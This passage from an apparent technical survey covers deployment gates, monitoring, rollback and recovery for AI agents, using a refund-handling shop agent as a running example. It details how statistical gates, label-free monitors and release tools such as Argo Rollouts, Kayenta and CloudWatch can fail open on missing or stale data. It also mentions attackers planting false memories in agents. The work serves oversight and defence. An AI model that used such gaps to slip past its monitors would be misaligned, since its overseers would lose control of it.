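3. It draws that many cases uniformly at random from a window of 1,024 and calculates their average loss.
4. It adds an anytime-valid radius, which gives the upper bound U.
5. If U is within the limit, it chooses a cheap action, such as recalibrating the model or doing nothing. If U is over the limit, it immediately hands cases to a fallback such as human review. It then schedules a rollback or, if it has rolled back within the past 400 steps, retraining.

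At step t, with n labels, the radius is

√(ln(π²n² / 6δₜ) / 2n), where δₜ = 6δ / (π²t²).

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average loss in the window is at most U at every step. It assumes that each loss lies between 0 and 1, and that the controller samples uniformly from the window without being influenced by labels it has not seen. Lamaakal and colleagues prove this by applying Hoeffding's inequality to each sample size at each step and dividing δ among these cases so that the error probabilities sum to at most δ. So if the window's true loss is over the limit, the gate closes, except with probability at most δ. The gate may also close when the classifier is fine.

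The controller was tested on tissue images from different hospitals (Camelyon17), pictures of objects in different artistic styles (DomainNet), and a stream of small photographs altered for the experiment. The error limit was 20%, δ was 5%, and each label arrived after a delay of 50 steps. The table shows how many steps had error above the limit.

| Controller | Camelyon17 | DomainNet | Altered photographs |
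|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 46 | 63 | 52 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 9 | 14 | 10 |
| Drift2Act without the certificate | 7 | 11 | 8 |
| Drift2Act | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the hospital images, the certificate raised the total cost from 18.7 to 24.6 units, where a rollback counts as 1.5 units and retraining as 12. It also shortened recovery after a drift from 98 steps to 62. Raising the label delay from 0 to 100 steps lengthened recovery from 54 steps to 78 and let through one violation. Cutting the label budget from 3,000 to 1,000 let through two violations.

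In simulated episodes where the right answers had changed, retraining lowered the error by an average of 10.5 percentage points, handing cases over by 6.5, and rollback by 6. Rollback's smaller effect makes sense, because an earlier model was also trained on the old answers.

The results are hard to reconcile with the formula, however. With 64 labels, the most the controller ever requests at once, the radius is 0.31 at the first step and 0.45 by step 1,000. The bound would therefore exceed the 20% limit even if every label were correct, and the gate would never open. Opening it at the first step would take 180 labels without an error. Yet a total cost of 24.6 units corresponds to at most 82 steps of handing cases over. Perhaps the experiments pooled labels across steps or used a tighter bound, but Lamaakal and colleagues do not explain. The theorem holds either way, but the table is weaker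 evidence because the gate that produced it may not be the one the theorem describes.

### Few labels and old labels

With this design, the gate needs no separate rule for missing labels, because when fewer labels arrive, n falls, the radius grows and the bound eventually crosses the limit.

Suppose the shop's gate counts only refunds from the past 30 days. Labels take ten days, so the usable ones cover refunds made between 10 and 30 days ago. If the auditors check 100 refunds a day, the gate has 2,000 labels. When the auditors go on leave, 100 labels drop out of the window each day and none replace them. After three days, 1,700 remain and the bound is 4.97%. On the fourth day, the bound reaches 5.06% and the gate closes.

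But this works only because the window is tied to today's date. If the gate instead used the most recent 2,000 labels, whatever their age, n would never fall. If the auditors then stopped auditing for a year, the gate would stay open based on last year's refunds.

Drift2Act, by Lamaakal and colleagues, defines its window in the main text as the latest 1,024 cases, but its algorithm uses a window that ends 50 steps ago because newer cases have no labels yet. The guarantee then covers the older window. Suppose the error jumps overnight from 5% to 50%. The average over the window passes 20% only when a third of its cases come from after the jump, which takes nearly 400 steps including the delay. Until then, the guarantee can hold while half the classifier's new answers are wrong. The label-free monitors would probably react sooner, but in this design they cannot close the gate. They only prompt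 more label requests and influence the choice among actions that need few resources.

A gate that must handle both problems therefore needs to discard labels past a certain age and allow for drift as the remaining ones get older. Its designers should also not assume that labels arrive at random. Within each of Drift2Act's tests, every label took the same number of steps to arrive, so labels for hard cases never took longer than labels for easy ones.

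Rollback is also harder to evaluate for agents than for classifiers. The controller can run a restored classifier on stored inputs and compare its answers with existing labels. But an auditor's label on a refund applies to what the agent did in that conversation, and the restored agent might have asked a different question and received a different reply. Unless the shop can reconstruct such cases, the restored policy has no recent labels, and a strict gate would stop it immediately.

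### When the evidence is inconclusive

Drift2Act's gate closes unless the labels show that the model is safe. The alarm designed by Zhang and colleagues instead requires evidence that the model has become worse. It sounds only when a lower bound on the model's average error since deployment exceeds its original error by more than a set tolerance. With few labels, the lower bound is low, so the alarm stays silent.

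Suppose the auditors check 200 refunds and find 14 mistakes, or 7%. The Hoeffding upper bound on the error rate is 15.7%, and the lower bound is below zero. A gate that requires proof of safety will therefore close, even though an alarm that requires proof of harm will not sound. Zhang and colleagues require proof of harm because replacing a model is expensive and they want to limit false alarms. But the absence of such an alarm is not evidence that the agent is working. A long-run average can also hide a recent change. If the error rate is 2% for 90 days and then 22% for ten, the average is still only 4%.

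*AgentAssay* runs a test scenario repeatedly and calculates a confidence interval for the pass rate. The verdict is a pass if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, a fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive if the interval straddles it. When the verdict is inconclusive, the gate sends the decision to a person.

In its example, the threshold is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs. The interval's lower bound is 78.9% after 50 runs and 82.6% after 100, so both verdicts are inconclusive. After 200 runs the lower bound is 85.3%, and the agent passes. A team that in practice kept adding runs until the interval cleared the threshold would be checking repeatedly with a formula meant for a single check.

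For that purpose *AgentAssay* offers a sequential test, which keeps a running score. Suppose a team requires a 90% pass rate, wants to catch a drop of 10 points, and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good agent and a 10% chance of wrongly passing a bad one. Each successful run then subtracts 0.118 from the score and each failure adds 0.693. Testing stops with a pass at −2.25 or a fail at 2.89, so an agent passes if its first 20 runs succeed and fails if its first five runs fail. On average the test needs about 52 runs for an agent at 90% and 34 for one at 80%, compared with 109 for a test of fixed size.

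The experiments provide little evidence of how well the gate blocks bad candidates, because the comparison of testing methods included no planted regressions and every agent's pass rate stayed at 100%. The sequential test used 78% fewer runs than the fixed one, but agents that never fail are the easiest case for it. The calculations also assume that runs are independent, which may be false if the model provider reuses stored responses or changes the model partway through.

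Sending inconclusive cases to a person works well before release, because the incumbent can serve customers in the meantime. If the agent is already running, the shop has to decide what happens during the review. Requiring staff approval for refunds is a reasonable default, since it limits the damage and produces new labels.

### Releasing some answers and withholding others

The gate can release some of an agent's work and hold back the rest. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a method that releases only the answers in which a model seems confident enough. In the paper's example, a hospital's contract allows at most 5% of its assistant's released answers to fail an automatic check of doses, contraindications and citations.

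The model answers each question five times, and its confidence is the share of answers that agree. The method considers 15 possible cut-offs. For each one it keeps a score that starts at 1 and changes like a gambler's wealth, in a game that is at best fair if the cut-off is unsafe. With a 5% cap and a stake of 0.5, an answer that passes the check multiplies the score by 1.025, and one that fails multiplies it by 0.525. If the cut-off is unsafe, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the cut-off is safe, and this holds however often anyone looks at the score. At this stake, reaching 20 takes 122 straight passes. The real method adjusts its stake to the record so far and requires a higher score, because it tests 15 cut-offs at once. It then uses the most permissive cut-off that has reached the required score, and releases nothing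 if none has.

The theorem bounds the failure rate among released answers at all times by 5% plus a margin that shrinks as more answers are released and an allowance for drift. Khosravi and Huo have to assume a limit on how far things change within each period, much as the shop assumed a limit of 0.1 points a day.

In tests on eight sets of questions, the method never exceeded its cap in 480 streams. At the caps chosen for the main comparison, it released between 29% and 72% of answers. Those caps were often loose. The cap for the medical questions was 20%, compared with 5% in the hospital example. The method also stayed within its cap in 100 streams from models that the researchers kept retraining, and in 160 streams that they ordered to be as difficult as possible. But it released nothing in nine of the 16 settings with this difficult ordering, which contradicts Khosravi and Huo's claim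 that it avoids total refusal in every setting.

The method needs a quick, deterministic check, and it excludes checks by another language model. The shop has such a check for the 30-day rule, but if it runs before payment, the agent can refuse any refund that fails. It is harder to tell whether a customer is being truthful about a broken lamp, and the shop must wait for its auditors to decide that.

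### Signals without labels and model judges

While it waits for labels, the shop can watch signals that don't need them, such as the number of refunds, the wording of messages or the agent's confidence. Solozobov tested a combination of such signals on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud dataset, with simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. The signals caught every planted change that affected the inputs. They missed changes in which the inputs looked the same but the right answers had changed.

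Tuning can't make a monitor that uses only inputs detect a failure that leaves those inputs unchanged. Fraudsters also have good reason to make their requests look ordinary. A busy holiday week, on the other hand, can shift every signal without making the agent any worse. Label-free signals are therefore useful for deciding where to send auditors, but the absence of an alarm is not enough to renew a certificate.

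Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence has a related weakness. Solozobov points out that these estimates assume the confidence is well calibrated, an assumption that tends to fail when the right answers change. The estimates then usually overstate the model's performance.

Another language model could judge every refund in place of the auditors. The judge makes errors, but Zhang and colleagues show how to correct for them with a few human labels. Suppose the judge flags 3% of 10,000 refunds. On a random 500 that the auditors also check, it again flags 3%, while the auditors find that 5% were wrong. The shop adds this two-point difference to the judge's 3% for all 10,000 refunds and estimates the failure rate at 5%. The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate.

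A poor judge makes the estimate noisier. If only 2% of refunds are wrong and the judge disagrees with the auditors on 5%, giving its verdicts full weight adds more noise than it removes. Zhang and colleagues include a setting that reduces this weight. In their tests on images, language-model outputs and telecommunications, the combined method gave more accurate and timely warnings than human labels alone or no labels.

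A judge can reduce the number of human labels a gate needs, but it cannot keep the gate open indefinitely without them, because the correction requires some fresh labels in every round. If the auditors are away, the shop can only reuse an old correction and hope that the judge makes the same mistakes on this month's refunds as on last month's. Methods that use no human labels need assumptions about the model's calibration, which Zhang and colleagues describe as difficult to validate.

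### Critical policy events

A critical policy event is so serious that even a very low rate matters, and a clean record is weak evidence against a low rate. If each action independently has probability p of causing such an event, the chance of seeing none in n actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 actions, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. After 3,000 clean refunds, the shop can therefore rule out only rates above about one in 1,000, at the usual 5% chance of error. If the agent handles 1,000 refunds a day, a rate just below that could still mean about one $5,000 payment to a stranger every day.

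As a rule of thumb, the bound after n clean actions is 3 divided by n, so ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean actions. Hoeffding's bound is especially loose here. After 3,000 clean actions it is 2.2%, compared with 0.1% under the rule of thumb. The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed an event, so actions taken while the logs were down do not count.

The actions must also be independent and resemble future ones. If the shop tested ten scripted messages 300 times each, it has learned mostly how the agent handles those ten messages, despite having 3,000 runs. An attacker who finds an eleventh that works can send it repeatedly. For the most serious events, the shop would be better off with a limit in the payment service, which can block a $5,000 refund however often the agent attempts one.

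## Simulations and surveys: which earlier version counts as safe and what restoring it repairs

A cap in the payment service can block a bad payment, but the shop still needs a version of the agent to serve future customers. If it stops using the current version, the obvious replacement is the last safe policy. Before restoring that policy, the shop should know how it was judged safe and how much of the damage would remain.

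### How a version earns its status

Lonkar's procedure, Evidence-Governed Evolution, takes a version through four states.

1. Candidate. The team freezes the new version, having already fixed what it will measure and how large a gain or loss matters.
2. Audit-passed. The version has passed statistical tests on fresh cases and every mandatory check, such as limits on its permissions and its access to data.
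3. Canary. The version handles a limited amount of real work and may not modify itself. If it misses its targets, the incumbent returns.
4. Committed. The version becomes the new incumbent.

Fresh cases are ones nobody used to build or tune the candidate. If the team improves the prompt after reading the audit results, the improved prompt is a new candidate and needs fresh cases.

The audit runs two versions on the same cases and compares their scores, which lie between 0 and 1. The candidate must beat the incumbent by a margin δ on at least one main objective, such as settling complaints. It must also pass a non-inferiority test on every protected capability, such as following the refund rules, by scoring no more than ε below a fixed reference version. As in safe policy improvement, the candidate replaces the incumbent only if a lower confidence bound clears each margin.

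The scores usually come from an automatic evaluator, which may be too generous to a candidate with a persuasive style. Lonkar estimates this bias much as the shop corrected its model judge, by having a more trusted procedure, such as human review, score a separate calibration sample. The lower bound is

average gain − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − average bias − √(8 ln(1/e) / m),

where n is the number of audit cases and m the number of calibration cases. For the j-th audit, with R tests and an overall error rate α, e is 3α / (π²j²R). The count j never restarts, even after a rollback, so the chance of ever adopting a version that breaks the margins stays below α.

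This protection requires many cases. Suppose there are three tests, α is 5%, and a candidate's true gain exceeds the margin by 0.1. To be nearly sure of passing the candidate, the first audit needs 16,913 audit cases and 67,651 calibration cases for each test. At 100 cases a day, the shop's auditors would spend almost two years on one calibration sample. If they judged every audit case themselves, they would not need to calibrate an evaluator, and the same formula would require about 4,200 cases, or six weeks' work. Lonkar's formulas are conservative, but a small shop will have to accept weaker evidence or test only for large differences.

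### What the simulation tested

Lonkar tested the calibration in a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random scores from known distributions, so it tests the statistics without involving a real agent. The simulation compared the calibrated rule with a naive rule that treated the evaluator's scores as accurate. Each condition had 3,000 campaigns of ten candidates. Every candidate had an even chance of being good, with a true gain of 0.25, or harmful, with a true loss of 0.10, and the required gain was 0.05.

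| Evaluator's bias | Campaigns with a harmful adoption, naive rule | Campaigns with a harmful adoption, calibrated rule | Good candidates accepted by the calibrated rule, 5,000 cases per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 52.6% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 76.2% |
| 0.25 | 2,997 | 0 | 65.7% |

The naive rule accepted every good candidate in every condition. The calibrated rule did so only once each sample had 20,000 cases or more.

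The naive rule fails suddenly because of the numbers Lonkar chose. When the bias is 0.10, a harmful candidate appears to break even and the rule rejects it, but when the bias is 0.25, the candidate appears to gain 0.15 and the rule accepts it. About three in 3,000 campaigns would contain no harmful candidate by chance, so the naive rule failed in practically every campaign that did contain one.

The calibrated rule can fail just as badly. In another run, the evaluator's bias was 0.25 on the audit cases but 0.05 on the calibration cases. The rule then adopted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns, even with 100,000 cases in each sample. The shop could make this mistake by calibrating its evaluator on simple refunds and then relying on it for disputed ones. The resulting "last safe policy" would have passed every test and still be worse than the version it replaced.

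### How small losses add up

As long as the reference version stays the same, no committed version should be more than ε worse than it on a protected capability. But the shop can't keep one reference forever, if only because model providers retire old models. Lonkar requires a bridge test at each replacement, in which the new reference may be at most ρ worse than the old one. After K replacements, a committed version A satisfies

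Q(A) − Q(A₀) ≥ −(ε + ρ₀ + ρ₁ + … + ρ₍K₋₁₎),

where Q is the average score on the capability and A₀ is the original reference. The proof simply adds up the permitted losses. It assumes that every comparison uses the same measure and the same mix of cases, and it holds with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose 98% of the original agent's refunds followed the rules and the shop tolerates a loss of one percentage point in each test. After five changes of reference, the next version could pass at 92%. In this worst case, restoring the previous version might recover only one of the six lost points, so it can be a poor choice for a rollback. A shop worried about slow decline should keep the original reference in working order and limit the total loss as well as the loss at each step.

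### What the shop has to restore together

Restoring an old policy requires more than restoring its prompt. Lonkar's recovery package also includes the agent's memory format, tool and interface versions, feature flags and routing, along with any steps needed to convert data. For the refund agent, the package might look like this:

| Part | What to save | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and settings | The provider has retired it |
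| Prompt | Full text, including examples | It refers to a tool that no longer exists |
| Memory | A snapshot and its format | The old code can't read records written since |
| Tools | Versions and interfaces | The order system now writes dates differently, so the agent miscounts the refund window |
| Permissions | What the version could do | The shop has since withdrawn some of those powers |
| Routing | Which requests go to which version | Some conversations stay with the faulty version |

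Permissions need different treatment from the other parts. *Everything Is a VisionBlock* (2026), which describes a tool for building 3D content, keeps access lists out of rollbacks because restoring an old list could bring back looser permissions. *MMLA* (2026), a design for agent memory, likewise applies current protections to restored content. The shop should save the old list but give the restored agent only the permissions that appear on both the old and current lists. If the February version could refund up to $500 and the shop has since cut the limit to $200, the restored version can refund up to $200.

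The written rules should also be current. An experiment in *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) changed the rules while software agents were working. Agents that acted on a saved copy of the old rule broke the new one in 120 of 240 runs. Agents that reread the rule before proposing an action broke it once and carried out all 120 actions that the new rule allowed. Adding a check on the rule's version number removed the remaining violation, but then only 83 of the 120 permitted actions went through. For rollbacks, this is a good reason to keep the refund window in a file that every version of the agent must read, rather than in the saved prompt.

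### Old content under a new version number

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes a model of agent governance that treats restoring old rules as a new release. If version 8 of the shop's authorisation rules contained a mistake, the shop would republish the content of version 7 as version 9 and revoke the credentials the system had issued under version 8.

The new number prevents confusion between computers that receive updates at different times. A server that already has version 8 may discard anything numbered 7 as out of date, but it will accept version 9. Revoking the credentials matters because an agent may already hold a signed permission to make a $5,000 refund, which it could still use after the rule allowing the refund is gone. Goujon's model is conceptual, and nobody has measured how well it works.

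*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) applies the same idea to the agents themselves. A restored version enters the system as a new candidate and needs fresh evidence and authorisation. It can't reuse old approvals or budgets it has already spent. If the advertising agent has committed $9,500 of its $10,000, it must still have only $500 left after Monday's version is restored.

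A shop cannot wait six weeks for an audit to provide fresh evidence while its agent gives money away. It could run the mandatory checks immediately, let the restored version answer questions, and have staff approve refunds until new labels arrive.

### Memory and unfinished work

Even a complete package restores only the agent's internal state. A snapshot can bring back the agent's memory, but a half-finished refund is partly under the payment company's control, and no one can take back an email that a customer has already read.

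*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on agents whose behaviour depends on what they stored in earlier sessions. It notes that an attacker can plant a false memory in one conversation that affects the agent's actions much later. That memory stays if the shop restores only the prompt, but restoring an old snapshot of the memory also loses legitimate records, perhaps including which customers have already had refunds. *AgentRewind* (2026) tries to avoid part of this problem by restoring the agent's context and working environment together, while keeping information from the failed attempt.

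Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. Only 27, or 6%, offered a way to roll back decisions that stored information had affected, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. The sample is not exhaustive. It began with 97 works and grew over fifteen rounds of searching, mostly for papers from 2023 to 2026. But eight of those rounds, which added 171 works, targeted subjects such as rollback, deletion and authority, so careless searching probably doesn't explain why so few works offered rollback.

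There is better experimental evidence on unfinished work. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when an action succeeds but the confirmation is lost. This could easily happen to the shop if it stopped the agent just after the payment company had accepted a refund. The main study used twelve simulated workflows and two small open models, with 2,880 pairs of runs, each consisting of a normal run and one that lost a confirmation. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In the pairs where they did, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. Simply retrying duplicated an action in 53.3% of trials.

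The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a code attached to a request so that the receiving server can recognise a repeat and ignore it. In tests with two commercial models, recovery rose only from 21.5% with simple retries to 33.2% with keys, because many of the simulated servers ignored the keys. When Sah and colleagues made every server honour them, recovery rose to 97.2% and duplicates disappeared. Because this improvement came from the servers, the shop can't get it by restoring a better prompt.

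Keys may not prevent a duplicate refund after a rollback. Sah and colleagues calculated theirs from the task, the tool and the exact content of the request. A restored version with a different prompt might word the reason for the refund differently, producing a new key and a second payment. The shop could base the key on the order number alone, since it allows only one refund per order.

Keys also don't help when a fault interrupts a multi-part action. In four such workflows, neither simple retries nor keys recovered any cases. Checking the state of the outside system before retrying recovered 25.9% of cases, all in one workflow. In the other three, the agent either couldn't see what had happened or had no permitted way to repair it.

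### Compensating actions

When nobody can restore the earlier state, it may still be possible to compensate for the action. Database engineers do this with a saga, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes as breaking a long transaction into smaller ones and pairing each with a compensating operation that undoes its effects. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first. In SagaLLM, as *POLAR* (2026) describes it, a language model prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work.

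The refund agent can compensate for cancelling an order by placing it again, if the item is still in stock. It can compensate for a mistaken refund by asking for the money back, but whether that works depends on the customer. Under *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the shop would classify each action beforehand as fully, partly or not at all compensable, and require explicit authorisation for the last kind. The paper also notes that agents working at the same time may have to coordinate. For example, if one agent cancels an order and another gives the customer a voucher for the inconvenience, reinstating the order leaves the customer with a voucher for a cancellation that has been reversed.

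Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration after an agent's action. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. They labelled 536 software tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they judged that 31 allow exact restoration, 18 allow compensation at a known cost, 39 are hard to recover from and 115 are irreversible.

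These are draft labels for a selected set of tools, and they may be too optimistic. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with the help of an AI system, the new ratings matched the old ones for 75 tools and were more severe for 67. Many disagreements were about whether an outsider might have noticed the change. That question is often decisive for the shop because customers see most of what its agent does.

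### Experiments on undo

Waghmare and Sufi also tested undo procedures on small files and databases. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. Merging the two sets of changes worked in the four tests where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where both had changed the same line, the merge procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later, and the loss was hidden because the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent changed it.

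If the shop restored last night's order database to remove the agent's mistakes, it would also remove this morning's orders. A match with the starting state therefore doesn't prove that the recovery succeeded. The shop would do better to reverse the agent's changes one by one, skipping any record that someone has altered since.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that undo helps. It describes a team of agents that repairs cloud services. Before each attempt, the system records the state of the service. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures severity from the number of alerts, broken service agreements and failed machines. If severity has risen, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. The system refuses any command it can't reverse and moves files to a backup instead of deleting them.

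With GPT-4o, the full system solved nine of 13 simulated failures. A version that retried without undoing its failed attempts solved three, and a version with only one attempt solved two. Retrying without undo was also slower, averaging about 20 minutes compared with 14 for the full system. Thirteen problems is a small sample, and GPT-4o is now an old model, but it is plausible that retrying without undo did worse because each failed repair left more for the next one to fix.

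The results on a second set of problems are less persuasive. The system solved nine of 18, but in eight cases it relied on restarting components, which happened to remove the artificial fault. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not work on real faults that persist.

*STRATUS* restored the service and then let the same agent try again, whereas a deployment gate restores an earlier agent and usually leaves its environment unchanged. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an earlier version would do better, but it suggests that any version will struggle if the damage is still there. The shop should repair half-finished refunds and corrupted records before the restored agent starts work.

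Chen and colleagues also prove that an attempt never ends with severity above its starting level, assuming that undo is exact and only one agent makes changes at a time. Severity can still rise during the attempt. In one of their examples, it climbs from 15 to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15, and a customer trying to pay before the undo would have noticed.

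## Operating guides, release software and law: what they prescribe

Even when a rollback works, some customers encounter the fault first. Operators of large websites accept this and decide in advance how much failure they will tolerate before someone has to act. They set these limits in their release software. Lawmakers have also begun to write requirements for stopping AI systems. The operating guides, software documentation and laws seldom report whether the measures they prescribe work.

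### Error budgets and burn rates

The shop's target of 99.9% successful requests over 30 days leaves an error budget of 0.1%. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a complete outage would use up the budget in 43.2 minutes.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* measures how fast a service uses up its error budget with a burn rate, which is the current error rate divided by the rate the target allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. If the target allows 0.1% of requests to fail, a burn rate of 14.4 means that 1.44% are failing. At that rate the budget lasts 50 hours, so each hour uses 2% of it.

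Google recommends four alerts as a starting point. Each fires only if the burn rate exceeds the threshold over both a long window and a short one.

| Burn rate | Long window | Short window | Budget spent over the long window | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | Page an engineer |
| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | Page an engineer |
| 3 | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | Open a ticket |
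| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | Open a ticket |

The long window shows that the service has used enough of its error budget to matter, and the short window shows that errors are still using it up. If every request fails and traffic is steady, the one-hour error rate passes 1.44% after 52 seconds. If the outage ends after two minutes, the one-hour rate stays above that threshold for almost another hour, but the five-minute rate falls below it within five minutes.

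These alerts call people, but the shop could connect the first one to an automatic rollback. The short window would then matter even more, because without it the gate could roll back an agent whose fault had already passed. The gate could also wrongly stop the restored version, because the one-hour rate would still include failures from before the rollback.

Requiring a fault to persist before anyone acts can miss serious failures, although it seems like a simpler way to avoid false alarms. In Google's example, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten. Each failure uses almost 12% of the monthly error budget, but an alert that requires ten continuous minutes of errors never fires.

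Burn rates also work poorly when there are few requests. If a service receives ten requests an hour, one failure makes the hourly error rate 10% and uses 13.9% of the month's budget. (Google gives this as a burn rate of 1,000, but the figures imply 100.) Adding artificial requests can help, but Google warns that they cover only some of what real users do and that their success can hide real users' failures.

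### Why availability targets miss wrong answers

Flagger, an open-source tool that releases new versions in steps, has two built-in checks, according to its *Metrics Analysis*. One counts the requests that do not end in a server error, and the other measures how long requests take. An agent that approves a $5,000 refund in half a second would pass both checks and do well on most availability measures, even if it should have refused the refund.

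Flagger also accepts custom measurements, so the shop could feed it the results of its refund audits. But Google's thresholds do not carry over well. With a target of 98%, the allowed error rate is 2%, so a burn rate of 14.4 means 28.8% of refunds are wrong. The fastest alert would therefore not fire if the agent got a quarter of them wrong. Google gives an extreme example with a 90% target, where even a total outage uses only 1.4% of the budget in an hour, so an alert set at 2% can never fire.

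The label delay is a bigger problem. If the agent starts getting 5% of refunds wrong, a burn rate of 2.5, it will have used 25/30, or 83%, of the monthly error budget when the first labels arrive ten days later. At 6% wrong, it will have used the whole budget by then. The shop can therefore use an audit-based error budget to decide whether to hold new releases, but the budget is too slow to trigger an emergency stop.

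The error budget for critical policy events is effectively zero. Google discusses a similar case, a service with a 99.999% target, where a total outage would use up the error budget in 26 seconds. No alert is fast enough to protect that target, so Google recommends designing the system to make a total outage very unlikely. For example, if a change is released to only 1% of users, a failure that affects all of them would take 43 minutes to use up the budget. For the shop, the equivalent safeguards are a canary release and a cap in the payment service.

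### How release tools treat missing measurements

Release tools differ widely in what they do when the value a threshold applies to is missing, and some let the candidate through by default.

Amazon CloudWatch, a monitoring service, can raise an alarm that starts a rollback. AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* describes four settings. An alarm can treat missing data as bad ("breaching") or good ("notBreaching"), keep its current state ("ignore"), or switch to a separate state called INSUFFICIENT_DATA ("missing"). The default for most measurements is "missing", so a complete loss of telemetry will not normally trigger the shop's rollback if it responds only to the ALARM state.

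AWS suggests treating missing data as "breaching" for a rollback alarm on a measurement that should arrive continuously, because a gap might mean that something is wrong. For alarms that stop, terminate or reboot one of its virtual servers, it recommends "missing" instead, because measurements can drop out while the server is healthy. The difference makes sense if the rollback alarm monitors a new release. When telemetry disappears just after a release, it is reasonable to suspect the release, and the team was watching the old version minutes earlier. If an agent has already run for three weeks, there is much less reason to think that an earlier version would do better.

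Even the "breaching" setting does not catch all missing data. A CloudWatch alarm can watch several series of measurements at once, such as one for each version of the agent. According to AWS, if one series disappears from the results, CloudWatch marks it as OK whatever the setting. The setting applies only to gaps within a series or when the query returns nothing. The shop could stop receiving measurements for one version while the alarm reported no problem with it.

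Kayenta compares a canary with a baseline on a set of measurements and gives the canary a score. If a measurement has no data, Kayenta labels it NODATA and continues. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* explains that an error counter may have no value because there were no errors. In Spinnaker's *Configure a canary*, the mustHaveData setting makes missing data count as a failure, but it is off by default. The "critical" setting, which lets one bad measurement fail the whole canary, is also off by default. With ten measurements in one group and a passing score of 90%, a canary could fail the one for refund rules and still pass.

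A sample configuration on the same page replaces undefined values of an error rate with zero. This is sensible if a value is undefined because no errors occurred, but if it is undefined because the monitoring is broken, the canary still gets an error rate of zero.

Argo Rollouts, which like Flagger releases new versions in steps, distinguishes failures from errors. Its *FAQ* describes a failure as a measurement that misses its condition and an error as trouble taking the measurement. According to Argo Rollouts' *Analysis & Progressive Delivery*, the effect of an undefined value depends on how the team writes its conditions. If the only condition is "success means at least 95%", an undefined value fails. If the team also writes "failure means below 95%", an undefined value meets neither condition, and the release pauses for a person to decide. The team can also write the condition so that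 an undefined value counts as success.

A timer can also let a candidate through. In one type of release, Argo Rollouts tests the new version before switching customers to it. If the team has set a time limit, called autoPromotionSeconds, and the test is still running when it expires, Argo Rollouts marks the test successful and switches the customers. It would do this even if the test was still waiting for auditors.

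Ending a test early can also produce misleading labels. *Analysis Run Returns Successful Phase*, a 2025 bug report by viv-ng on Argo Rollouts 1.6.6, shows a measurement marked successful after three errors and one failure. Another measurement had produced five errors in a row, and the tool was already ending the test. This fits the documented behaviour, in which a test that ends early counts as successful unless it has exceeded its failure limit. This is only one user's report, but it is relevant to anyone who later treats these labels as proof that a version was validated.

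For Flagger, the best evidence is also a user's log. In the log yashp24 (2024) posted in *Halt advancement no values found for kuma metric request-success-rate*, Flagger found no values for the success rate and kept the canary at 5% of traffic. The canary eventually failed.

| Tool | What happens by default when data are missing | Settings that matter | Does it fail open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argo Rollouts | Undefined values fail, pause or pass the release, depending on the conditions | Success and failure conditions; failureLimit (default 0, so no failures allowed); autoPromotionSeconds | Only if the conditions or the timer allow it |
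| Flagger | The canary's share stops growing, and the canary later fails, in yashp24's log | Accepted range and time window for each measurement | Not in that log |
| Kayenta | The measurement does not automatically fail the canary | mustHaveData (default off); nanStrategy (default: remove undefined values); critical (default off) | Yes |
| CloudWatch | The alarm enters INSUFFICIENT_DATA; alarms on Amazon's DynamoDB database keep their current state | Treatment of missing data (default "missing", or "ignore" for DynamoDB) | Yes, if only ALARM triggers the rollback |

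The shop can remove the ambiguity that Spinnaker describes by having the refund service report "0 violations" every minute when there are none, instead of sending nothing. Missing data then always means a fault, so the shop can safely treat it as a failure.

Old labels are harder for these tools to detect. If a program publishes the latest audit result every minute and the auditors go on leave, it will keep publishing 98%, and all four tools will keep receiving data that looks healthy. The shop would need to publish the age of the labels as a separate measurement and set a limit on it.

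Argo Rollouts' tests also end soon after a release. By default, it keeps the old version running for only 30 seconds after switching customers to the new one. A rollback within that time is immediate, but a later one takes the old version through the same steps as any new release. A shop that waits ten days for labels will be too late for an immediate rollback unless it changes the setting.

### Netflix's automatic stop

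*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a Netflix platform that deliberately broke parts of the company's video service and had an automatic stop that relied on fast but crude data. In the paper's example, the platform turned off for 1% of users the feature that remembers where a viewer stopped watching, then compared them with another 1% to see whether people could still start a video.

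Netflix's main telemetry was typically five minutes old, which was too old to protect viewers if an experiment went badly. The engineers added a second stream that counted successful and failed attempts to start a video. It updated every second, with a delay of a few seconds. If the harm to customers looked excessive, the platform ended the experiment. Kayenta did the more careful statistical comparison after the experiment ended.

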